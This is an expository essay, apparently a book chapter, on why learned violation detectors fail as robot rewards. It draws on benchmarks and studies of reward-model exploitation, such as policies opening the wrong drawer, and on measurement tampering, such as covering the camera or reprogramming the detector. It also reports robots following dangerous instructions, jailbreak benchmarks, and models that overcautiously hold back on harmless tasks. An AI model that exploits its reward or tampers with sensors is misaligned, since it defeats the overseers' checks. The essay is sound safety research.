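The jacket is a *shortcut*, a feature that coincided with violations in the training data but has no necessary connection to them. An engineer has to suspect this shortcut before thinking to film the safety officer watching someone make soup.

The benchmark *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model can sometimes achieve without the evidence it is supposed to use. It tests vision-language models on 1,632 tasks, each with an instruction and one or more pictures of a robot's situation, taken from generated videos rather than real robots. The model must choose a response, such as going ahead, refusing or taking precautions, and in most tasks must also explain the risk and propose the next action. It scores only if every part is right.

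When the researchers removed the pictures, GPT-5.6 Sol still got 32.3% of the single-picture tasks completely right, down from 50.3% with them. The other four models in this test kept between 58% and 75% of their normal scores. Sometimes the instruction is enough, because a request to hurt someone is harmful whatever the picture contains. Even so, a good score is weak evidence that a model has found the hazard in the picture.

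The researchers also shuffled the earlier frames in tasks that had several. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 13 percentage points, but the other four models' scores hardly changed, so those models made little use of the order of events. A kitchen detector that ignored order could not distinguish a robot that cut lettuce and then raw chicken from one that cut the chicken first.

### Two detectors with the same score

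Even without the yellow jacket, the clips would fit more than one rule, because the actor snatches her hand away from the pan in every staged burn. A detector that flags a hot object touching skin and one that flags a hand moving away quickly would both label every clip correctly. But the second would miss a cook with nerve damage who leaves her hand on the hot pan, and would wrongly flag one who jumps back from a splash of cold water.

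This is called *underspecification* because the training examples and the test do not determine which detector the engineers will get. Training the same network twice from different random starting values can produce detectors that score equally on the test but behave differently in a new kitchen. Similarly, Aguilar and colleagues' two sine-wave networks, which received different inputs, were equally accurate on the training cycle but gave very different results on the next.

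Shortcuts and underspecification often occur together, but they require different checks. An engineer can find a shortcut by examining which features a single detector depends on, but finding underspecification requires training several detectors and looking for cases on which they disagree. If all of them rely on the yellow jacket, they will make the same mistakes, and comparing them won't reveal the shortcut.

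### Violations nobody included

The staged clips contain burns and cuts but no poisonings. A robot that mixes bleach with ammonia produces a toxic gas, but the camera shows only a robot pouring two liquids into a cup. The detector has no examples that connect this scene with injury.

RoboHarm, a test on real robot arms, included five dangerous instructions. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* reports results for three systems, each given every instruction 20 times. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll. But it completed the task of heating a can of compressed air, which could explode, in 16 of 20 trials, and put a power bank in water in eight of 20. GPT-6 Astra refused to stab the doll in one trial and stabbed it in 17 of the other 19.

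In some trials the robot was too clumsy to carry out the dangerous action. According to ČT24's television report *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*, Fable put a screwdriver into a toaster six times out of 20 and Astra seven times, and in the rest they tried and failed. The report adds that the systems did especially badly when the possible harm was less visible.

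RoboHarm shows that a robot's caution about one obvious kind of harm can be a poor guide to its behaviour with another. It measures what the systems did, so it cannot show whether they failed to recognise a hazard or recognised it and carried on. It also used only one wording for each instruction and does not identify which hazards were missing from the systems' training data.

A familiar kind of event can look unfamiliar to a detector when the scene changes, as happened with EvoHIL's success classifier, or when the camera image gets worse. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, a Romanian news report, describes tests by Robocurve in which robots exceeded an accepted level of risk 27% of the time. When the researchers deliberately blurred the camera images, the figure rose to 88%.

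### Labellers who disagree

A detector can also learn the wrong concept because its labels are inconsistent. One common measure of agreement between labellers is *kappa*, which allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each label half of the clips as violations, they will agree on 50% by chance. If they agree on 92%, κ is (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.84.

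Three experts independently relabelled 320 of the benchmark's tasks by choosing the right response for each. Cui and colleagues measured the experts' agreement using a version of kappa for more than two labellers, which was 0.84 for single pictures and 0.81 for sequences. The majority's choice matched the benchmark's answer for 94.0% of single pictures and 91.7% of sequences. This is good agreement, but the benchmark had already been corrected by experts, who re-examined 152 of the original 1,697 tasks, changed 71 and removed 65.

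Small labelling errors do more damage when violations are rare. Suppose 10 clips in 10,000 show an injury, and labellers catch all 10 but also mark 1% of the harmless clips as injuries. The training set then has about 100 false injuries and 10 real ones, so a detector that reproduced the labels perfectly would be wrong about 91% of the clips it flagged.

Careless labelling mistakes tend to cancel out if several people label each clip. But more labels don't resolve a disagreement about the rule, such as when one labeller counts bruises as injuries and another does not. If the first labels the morning clips and the second labels the evening ones, the detector may learn to treat bruises as violations only in daylight.

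When researchers build benchmarks, they often discard the cases on which people disagree. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it removes many of the borderline cases that Yudkowsky's argument concerns. The measured accuracy then applies only to cases on which people mostly agree.

### Do pretrained models already have the concept?

A designer today would normally start with a large vision-language model rather than train a detector from nothing on 1,000 clips. These models have already been trained on enormous collections of text and pictures, including many descriptions of burns, cuts and poisonings. In the three-sensor kitchen, such a model could supply the fact that hot objects burn people, which is missing from the seven harmless examples. It could also ignore the yellow jacket, since its training data include plenty of yellow jackets without injuries. This is the most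 serious reply to Yudkowsky's argument, and it resembles Hibbard's prediction that a sufficiently capable learner would pick up the human consensus.

The reply contains three separate claims: that a model can state what counts as an injury, that it can recognise an injury in sensor data, and that a designer can safely use its verdicts as a reward. There is good evidence for the first. Models recognise some events in sensor data but fail on many others, and the evidence does not establish that their verdicts are safe to use as a reward.

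### Stating what counts as harm

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (March 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models can tell if an instruction to a robot or a person is undesirable. For one part of the benchmark, the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to turn emergency-room reports from about 100 US hospitals into situations, each with actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one example, someone is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is not to use the guard.

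Another part starts from ordinary video frames of robots and people doing chores. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator edits the frame to match. The vision-language model then writes a context and several instructions for the new scene. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, and people voted on the labels for 1,140 of them. Because models could often judge these instructions without the picture, the researchers also took 59 photographs to go with instructions whose safety depends on the image. For example, "Place finger under this" is harmless or dangerous depending on what "this" refers to.

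On the hospital part, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89.7% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 90.6%, compared with 49.2% for random answers.

The researchers also tested *robot constitutions*, lists of plain-language rules that a designer places at the start of a model's instructions. They generated many of the rules from the altered pictures. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. To amend a rule, a language model generates a situation in which following it would be wrong, then rewrites the rule to cover that situation. For instance, Asimov's First Law would forbid a robot surgeon from cutting a patient, so an amendment adds the idea of minimising harm.

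The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people across the whole benchmark under four of the 339 constitutions. For the last column, the researchers told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Agreement, normal | Agreement, good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
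| Nine rules from Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the last row. In normal use, the longest constitution improved agreement by only about four percentage points, and part of that gain may come from the wording of the question. Without a constitution, the researchers asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which they considered more ambiguous than asking whether it broke a rule.

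A three-word constitution, "Do no harm", reached 86.3% in normal use. It doesn't mention chainsaws or mandolines, so the model must have supplied almost all of the detail itself. This supports Hibbard's view that a learner can pick up much of the human consensus. The long constitutions mattered more when the model's own judgement was compromised.

Explicit rules also produced some odd verdicts. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also flagged cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. The researchers note that people disagree about the egg case.

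*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the ASIMOV benchmark. Five people labelled each situation, and the researchers removed those with low agreement. In one of the 319 written situations, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy when choosing the most likely type of injury from four options. The top models scored 74% when judging how an action would change the risk. A newer ASIMOV benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, tests whether people can trick robot models into unsafe behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

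### Recognising success from video

In all of these written tests, someone has already described the scene in words. The kitchen robot's detector would have to start from camera images and other sensor readings.

Some of the best results for recognition concern whether a robot has completed its task. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) used general video-language models that had not been trained to score robots. A model received a video, followed by a statement that the video showed a robot completing a named task. The score was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "True" as the next word. For successful attempts, the average score was −1.68 (corresponding to a probability of about 19%) when the statement named the correct task and −5.04 (about 0.6%) when it named a different one, so the score depends heavily on which task is named.

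To detect success, they combined several such scores and tested the result on 279 attempts (150 successes and 129 failures). The best model reached a *ROC-AUC* of 0.965, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect ones 1. The model therefore ranked about 680 of the 19,350 possible success-failure pairs in the wrong order. A classifier trained specifically to score robots reached 0.930.

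ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks violations above other cases. It does not depend on a threshold, but the detector needs one to label a case as a violation. If the scores for violations and non-violations follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.965 can catch 90% of violations while wrongly flagging 10% of non-violations. In 10,000 kitchen clips with ten injuries, it would catch nine injuries and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

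Putting the question to a model in the format used for chatbots could also substantially reduce its performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interface requires that format, which may partly explain why the model tracked task progress less well than much smaller open models.

Task success is also a different label from "no violation". A robot that puts a cup on the correct shelf has completed its task even if it hit the cook with its elbow on the way.

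### Recognising danger

Jindal and colleagues found that models recognised risks less accurately in generated videos of five to ten seconds than in written situations. The gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also asked for the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini's answer was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos.

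In another test, each model received a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load, and had to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of responses broke the limits. A model may correctly repeat a 20-kilogram load limit and then point to an obviously heavier object.

Those models date from 2025. Cui and colleagues' benchmark includes newer ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, getting 56.1% of single-picture tasks and 61.5% of sequences completely right. This standard is stricter than a yes-or-no label because the explanation and the next action must also be right. Two of the paper's other measures are closer to missed violations and false alarms.

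| Model, single-picture tasks | Went ahead when it should not have | Held back on a harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.7% | 1.9% |

"Held back" includes refusing, asking an unnecessary question, or adding an unnecessary precaution. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely went ahead when it should have held back, but it would have interfered with about half of the harmless tasks. The small Qwen model made the opposite mistake.

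Tabbara and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked models whether a robot had already broken a rule. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the most accurate, missed many violations but raised few false alarms. Google DeepMind (2026) had announced it as a model specialised for robot reasoning, including success detection. Predicting danger from an instruction is a different task from noticing a disturbed wine bottle, so a designer cannot assume that a model that readily flags problems in one will do so in the other. Google has since released a successor that works from raw video instead of still pictures, so that it can catch spills and slips. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google claims that the successor has the highest accuracy at success detection, but the comparison is Google's own.

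A more direct test is to put one model in the same situation twice, first in words and then in control of a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) did this with five Claude models and six everyday situations. The models were nearly always safe in the written versions, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers, who worked at or with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, designed the situations to expose failures, so the results do not show how often accidents would happen in homes. They do show that a model can answer well about a danger described in words and behave much worse when it has to work out the situation for itself.

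### From a verdict to a reward

Some studies have used labels or scores of this kind in training, with good results. Jindal and colleagues first trained a Gemini Robotics model on worked examples from 200 pairs of a picture and a physical limit. They then used reinforcement learning to penalize the model each time it pointed inside a box drawn around a forbidden object. The trained model had a lower violation rate than every major model they compared it with. But human annotations determined which objects were forbidden, so the penalty did not depend on another model's output. The pictures were also fixed, so the model could not move an object or block the camera.

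Chen, Harrison and colleagues used a model's scores in training. They collected 50 human demonstrations for each of six tasks and trained a robot arm to imitate them, giving more weight to steps after which the score rose. This worked better than ordinary imitation on all six tasks, and the result for picking up a cube rose from 7 to 10 out of 10. However, the robot was copying recorded demonstrations, so unlike a kitchen robot trained by reinforcement learning, it was not exploring for new behaviour that would earn a high score.

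Training on safety labels can also make a model too cautious. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 examples of safe responses. Afterwards, both models held back on 71.9% of harmless tasks with several frames, up from 10.5% and 47.4% before training. Counting only missed violations would hide this problem, because neither trained model went ahead on any task with several frames where it should have held back.

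In an article in *Science Robotics*, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford argue that robots need to judge context in a way that chatbots usually do not. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives their example of pouring hot water, which is fine if it goes into a mug and dangerous if it goes onto someone's hand. To make robots safer, they recommend explicit rules, training data that include information about safety, and safety checks at several stages, because any one check may fail. Their argument includes no experiment showing that a model's verdict would work as a reward.

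Cui and colleagues' scoring method suggests how accurate such verdicts can be under favourable conditions. They used GPT-5 to mark other models' answers against the correct ones. On 300 single-picture tasks, its verdicts matched the human ones 93.7% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 99.0% of the time. GPT-5 also passed 4.5% of the answers that people had failed. A kitchen robot's judge would have no correct answer to compare with. A robot trained on the judge's verdicts would also be rewarded for every bad action the judge passed, so such actions could become much more common than in the test.

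## What does training against a detector do to it?

Engineers usually test a detector on recordings of a robot that has not yet trained against it. Training then penalizes only the violations the detector catches, so the missed ones make up a growing share of the total. The detector can therefore become much worse at catching violations even though its code stays the same.

### How training reweights behaviour

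Many training methods penalise a policy for departing from the initial policy, which helps to keep the robot from drifting into strange behaviour. They look for the policy with the highest value of:

average reward − b × distance from the initial policy

The distance here is the *KL divergence*. To compute it, we multiply each outcome's new probability by the logarithm of (new probability / old probability) and add up the results. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The number b sets the strength of the penalty, so a small b allows large changes.

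At the best policy, moving a little probability from one outcome to another cannot raise the total. This is true only if reward − b × ln(new probability / old probability) has the same value for every outcome. Solving for the new probability gives:

new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(reward / b)

In an invented example, each of the kitchen robot's runs ends in one of three ways. A safe completion earns 0.6. A missed violation earns 1.0, because reaching across the cook saves time and brings no penalty. A caught violation saves the same time but incurs a penalty of 1, so it earns 0. The table applies the formula with b = 0.25. The last column shows each product divided by the sum of all three, 9.69.

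| Outcome | Before training | Reward | exp(reward / b) | Product | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | 60% | 0.6 | 11.0 | 6.61 | 68.2% |
| Caught violation | 35% | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 3.6% |
| Missed violation | 5% | 1.0 | 54.6 | 2.73 | 28.2% |

The detector catches 87.5% of violations before training (35 of every 40) and about 11% afterwards (3.6 of every 31.8). It would still give any recording the same label as before.

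After training against the detector, the robot commits violations in 31.8% of runs, down from 40%, and the detector now misses nearly all of them. Reported violations fall from 35% of runs to 3.6%, so an engineer who relied on the detector would think the training had worked very well.

A larger penalty hardly helps. If the penalty for a caught violation were 10 points instead of 1, caught violations would almost disappear, but missed violations would still make up 29.2% of runs. A better detector does help, but training multiplies the ratio of missed to caught violations by 54.6, whatever the starting ratio. The detector would have to catch 99.7% of violations before training to catch 87.5% afterward.

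The result also depends on how hard the training pushes:

| b | Safe completions | Caught violations | Missed violations | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 69.2% | 22.2% | 8.6% | 72.0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 48.6% |
| 0.25 | 68.2% | 3.6% | 28.2% | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 18.0% | 0.03% | 82.0% | 0.03% |

With gentle training, safe completions and missed violations both become more common because their rewards are above the starting average of 0.41. With harder training, the outcome with the highest reward displaces the others, and safe completions become rarer than they were at the start.

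This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. People usually shorten this to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." In the kitchen, the number of reported violations is a reasonable guide to the real number until training starts to push the reported number down.

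### Early classifiers used as rewards

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using human judgements. People compared pairs of short video clips, and a reward model learned to predict which clip they would prefer. One simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball instead learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The camera's picture was accurate, but people could not judge depth from that angle. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

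Engineers found the same problem when they trained classifiers on images of finished tasks and used the scores as rewards. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, warned that a policy can exploit such a classifier just as it can exploit a reward written by hand. Their method, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier while the policy learns:

1. The user supplies examples of the desired outcome.
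2. The current policy runs, and the computer records the states it reaches.
3. The classifier trains to tell the user's examples from those states.
4. The policy trains on the new classifier's scores, and the process returns to step 2.

If the policy finds a state that wrongly gets a high score, that state becomes a negative example in the next round. But VICE needs a lot of data. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that VICE usually needed about 50,000 examples of success when the observations were images.

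Singh and colleagues explain that a classifier trained only once is easy to exploit because the policy can reach states unlike any in the training data, and the classifier will mislabel some of them as "success". Preventing this in advance would require negative examples from the whole range of possible states, which is impractical for the same reason that nobody can list every violating combination of readings.

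They instead asked a person for new labels during training. At fixed intervals, the robot looked at the images collected since the last question and showed its user the one that the classifier had scored as most likely to be a success. The classifier then trained on the user's yes-or-no answer. A single training run used 25 to 75 questions, although the robot passed through tens of thousands of states or more. They combined the questions with a more data-efficient version of VICE and trained real robots to push mugs onto a coaster, drape cloth and put books on a shelf, with one to four hours of practice.

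A standard approach is to ask the user about the images the classifier is least certain of, but Singh and colleagues found that this did not work very well. A policy is trained to get high scores, so the mistakes it exploits are failures that the classifier labels as successes. An image with a low score cannot be one of them, so asking about it would waste the user's time.

A violation detector has the opposite weakness, since the policy benefits when the detector labels a violation 0. The equivalent check would ask a person about runs that earned a high reward and no violation label. But most of a robot's runs have no violation label, and most of those are harmless, so the person would have to check many more cases to find each mistake. VICE's shortcut of treating the policy's own states as negative examples does not work here either. An untrained robot rarely gets a book onto the shelf,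 so nearly all its states are failures, but we cannot assume that nearly all of a kitchen robot's behaviour injures people.

The problem persists with large pretrained models. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gave a general vision-language model the observations and the task instruction (assemble a nut), and used its yes-or-no answer as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the policy never learned the task because the model often reported success before the robot had finished.

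### Full marks for the wrong object

RoboReward is a vision-language model trained specifically to score robots from 1 to 5. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the paper's own reward model, Robometer, by using each to train a real robot arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. Each attempt ended when the reward model labeled it a success.

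RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the arm had picked up something other than the bowl. It produced 6 correct reports of success and 45 false ones, while Robometer produced 18 correct reports and no false ones. After about 40 minutes of practice, the policy's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

In a second task, the arm had to put a corn cob in a pot and then cover it with the lid. The untrained policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the maximum score. After training on RoboReward's scores, the policy still dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate stayed at 20%. When trained on Robometer's scores instead, the policy reached a 70% success rate.

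Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, to teach it to give no reward for doing a different task well. It made no mistakes with the bowl, which suggests that this training worked in that scene. But a later study found that in another scene, Robometer made the same kind of mistake as RoboReward.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, a 2026 preprint, Luo, Xu and colleagues tested what happens when a robot trains on Robometer's scores. (This is not the Luo whose success classifiers PAKT's method is based on.) In the main experiment, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A run succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. It is a *wrong-object failure* if the task fails and the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The simulator supplies these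 measurements, and Robometer never receives them.

Robometer gets eight frames from a camera and the instruction "open the middle drawer". The reward is the probability of success it assigns to the last frame. The researchers ran the training five times, with 5,040 attempts each time, starting from a policy that had learned by imitating demonstrations. For comparison, they trained five more policies from the same start, with a reward based on how far the middle drawer actually opened instead of Robometer's score. They tested every policy on the same 512 simulated cases.

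Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. In the control, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The two groups had the same task, starting policy and training method, so the difference comes from the reward. Training on RoboReward had a similar effect, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6.

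The researchers then ran the starting policy and three policies from each group on a real arm, without further training. Each row of the real-robot table covers 120 trials.

| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
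| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |

On the real robot, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 29 trials and the control policies in 12. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so we can be fairly confident that the Robometer policies make this error more often, but we don't know precisely how much more often. The two groups' success rates were too close to tell which was higher.

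A second simulated experiment, which followed individual test cases, used a different drawer layout and started from a policy already trained on both reward models. Over five Robometer training runs, 302 cases in which the arm had achieved little became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. The policy was mostly turning unproductive attempts into productive ones, though often on the wrong drawer.

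### Why the usual checks passed

An engineer would normally check that a reward model can tell success from failure before training on it, and that the robot succeeds more often after training. Robometer passed both checks. On the starting policy's runs, its ROC-AUC was 0.850, meaning that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time.

But the 424 failures were of two kinds. In 352 of them the arm neither opened the middle drawer far enough nor pulled the upper one out. These were easy to recognise, and the ROC-AUC for successes against them was 0.914. For successes against the 72 wrong-object failures, it was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

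(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

The easy failures make up 83% of the total, so they dominate the average.

Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction while keeping the recordings the same. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every kind of run scored close to zero, so Robometer's scores did depend on the type of task. But when the instruction named the top drawer, runs that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.747, while the wrong-object failures, which had opened the top drawer, averaged 0.602. The scores therefore depended little on which drawer the instruction named.

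The reweighting formula makes outcomes that score above average more common. On the starting policy's runs, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all runs was 0.32. Training therefore made both outcomes more common, even though wrong-object failures scored slightly lower than successes.

Harder training can lower the success rate, as in the last row of the invented example. In one set of experiments, the researchers kept the policy fixed and trained only a small program that chose which of 24 patterns of random noise to feed into it. One resulting policy's average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, but out of 64 test runs, its successes fell from 12 to 4 and its wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. An engineer checking the success rate would notice the problem here, but not in the main experiment.

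### Predicting the fault before training

The formula uses only the starting policy's behaviour and the scores it receives, so it can predict a problem before training begins. Luo and colleagues turned it into a check:

1. Run the starting policy on the test cases.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the runs they could replace. If it is higher, expect them to become more common.

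The last step requires knowing something about the policy. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other run, so we compare it with the average over all runs.

In a second task, a simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, not its colour, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the right cube, and the comparison was between those two outcomes. Robometer gave higher scores when the arm took the cube from the second of the two positions. With a nearly red decoy, the cube's starting position affected the score more than whether it was the right cube.

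The researchers made predictions for three arrangements before training on them:

| Arrangement | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly red decoy in the second position | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Nearly red decoy in the first position | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Decoy in the second position, sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

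All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, training on true success instead of Robometer's score eliminated the wrong stacks. Swapping the positions of two cubes was therefore enough to turn Robometer from a harmful reward into a useful one.

The check was right in nine studies in total, though the researchers made two of those predictions after training. These results are encouraging, but all nine studies come from one team and cover only two tasks.

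The formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. To estimate the effect of Robometer training on the drawer task, the researchers reweighted the starting policy's 512 runs until their average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases over eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For a reward that multiplied Robometer's score by that of a second classifier, the formula predicted that success would rise by 27.7 points, but it rose by 15.5. Reweighting can only change how common existing behaviours are, while training can also produce new ones.

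### Repairing the reward

Several simple repairs failed. Gentler training only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. The researchers also tried scoring each run under the instruction for the wrong drawer and subtracting the result, but the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Another rule gave no reward if the arm moved an object by more than a millimetre and the instruction did not name that object. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer that far, and training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

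The repair that worked changes the frames instead of the reward model. After each run, the computer uses the simulator's record to redraw the eight frames with every object that the instruction does not name back where it started, and Robometer scores the new frames. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position, so the run earns little reward.

On the starting policy's drawer runs, the repair lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures. Training roughly matched this prediction, with wrong-object failures rising by 1.9 points and success by 14.1, close to the results of training on true completion. On the real robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials,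 compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the repair eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the gain came from resetting the objects. The method needs no human labels, only a simulator that records the exact position of everything in the scene. The real robot benefited only because its policy had trained in simulation.

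Training on a classifier of true success also worked. From the second starting policy, it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The classifier had learned from 384 labelled runs, most of them from policies already trained against various rewards, so its examples included the kinds of behaviour that training tends to produce.

### From wrong drawers to injuries

CriticHack's labels record success and the use of wrong objects, not safety violations. Errors such as opening the wrong drawer are harmless, so its percentages don't measure how often a kitchen robot would injure someone. The reweighting formula still applies to safety violations, because it depends only on how often each outcome occurs and how much reward it earns. Training exploits false positives when a success detector supplies the reward, and missed violations when a violation detector supplies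 a penalty.

The kitchen robot's designer could run the same check by comparing the average reward of missed violations with the average over all runs. In the invented example these are 1.0 and 0.41, so the designer would predict the increase. The designer could not predict it from the overall accuracy of 95%.

However, the check requires some missed violations. If they occur once in 1,000 runs, there is a 60% chance that 512 runs will contain none. To collect more, the designer would need a realistic simulator of burns and cuts. Someone must also label the runs without relying on the detector.

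Resetting the scene is harder to adapt. It removes the reward for moving the wrong drawer but adds no penalty. If the computer put an injured cook back where she had been standing, unhurt, the new pictures would lack the evidence a violation detector needs.

Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces and was not trained to predict safety-critical states. They suggest adding a component that learns from safety labels. That component would be a violation detector, and training a robot against it would change the cases the detector has to classify.

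The detector's designers could ask for new labels during training, as Singh and colleagues did, by having a person review runs that the detector had labelled 0. In the invented example, 50 such runs would contain about four violations before training and about 15 afterwards. The later sample would also contain more of the behaviour that training had made common, which the detector most needs to learn.

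## How can a label refer to the event behind the readings?

The policies that opened the wrong drawer exploited their reward model while every sensor worked normally. A robot can also change the readings. Suppose a tea towel covers the kitchen robot's camera just before the cook gets burnt. The images show no burn, so the detector returns 0. Researchers call it *measurement tampering* when a system changes the sensor readings without changing what they were meant to measure. This doesn't require an intention to deceive. If a towel lands on the lens by accident and the robot avoids a penalty of 100 points as a result, training makes the movements that put it there more common.

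The designer wanted to penalise injuries, but the detector penalises images of injuries. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with a glove. A person puts a glove in front of a webcam and presses a button to mark it as a positive example. "A glove is there" and "the image looks like a glove" both fit every such example. A machine that learned the second could reach its goal by showing the webcam a picture of a glove on a monitor.

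Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, describes getting a machine to learn the version about the glove as an open problem. He suggests a small test for any proposed solution, in which a machine that has a causal model of its surroundings and can fake its own sensor data should still pursue the real object.

*Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay on specifying goals for AI systems, points out that nobody can list in advance every trick that would fool the classifier, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed. Adding pictures of gloves on monitors to the training set and labeling them negative would therefore leave other tricks uncovered. The kitchen robot's designer could include clips with a towel over the lens and still leave out steam, a camera turned to the wall, and a cook standing behind the fridge door.

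### What the robot scores

Whether the robot gains by tampering depends on what it scores when it compares plans. Suppose the robot can predict the results of its actions. It earns 6 points for cooking carefully. It earns 10 for rushing, but rushing burns the cook, and the robot loses 100 points if the detector reports the burn. Covering the camera or reprogramming the detector takes time, which lowers the score by 1 point. The table gives each plan's score under three designs.

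| Plan | Reward the robot expects to receive | Present detector applied to predicted readings | Correct injury classifier applied to predicted states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook carefully | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rush | −90 | −90 | −90 |
| Reprogram the detector to return 0, then rush | 9 | −91 | −91 |
| Cover the camera, then rush | 9 | 9 | −91 |

A robot that maximises the reward it expects to receive prefers either kind of tampering to careful cooking. Many robots trained by reinforcement learning do not plan this way, but if they tamper by chance, training reinforces the tampering.

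In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed *observation-utility* agents, which score predicted futures with their current scoring function. This removes the incentive to reprogram the detector, because the robot's current detector would still return 1 for the predicted images of the burn, even if the reprogrammed one would return 0. But the detector still takes images as input, so the robot gains by covering the camera. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a system that learns from examples how to build bridges. With either of these designs, the system has an incentive to play a video of bridge-building to its own camera.

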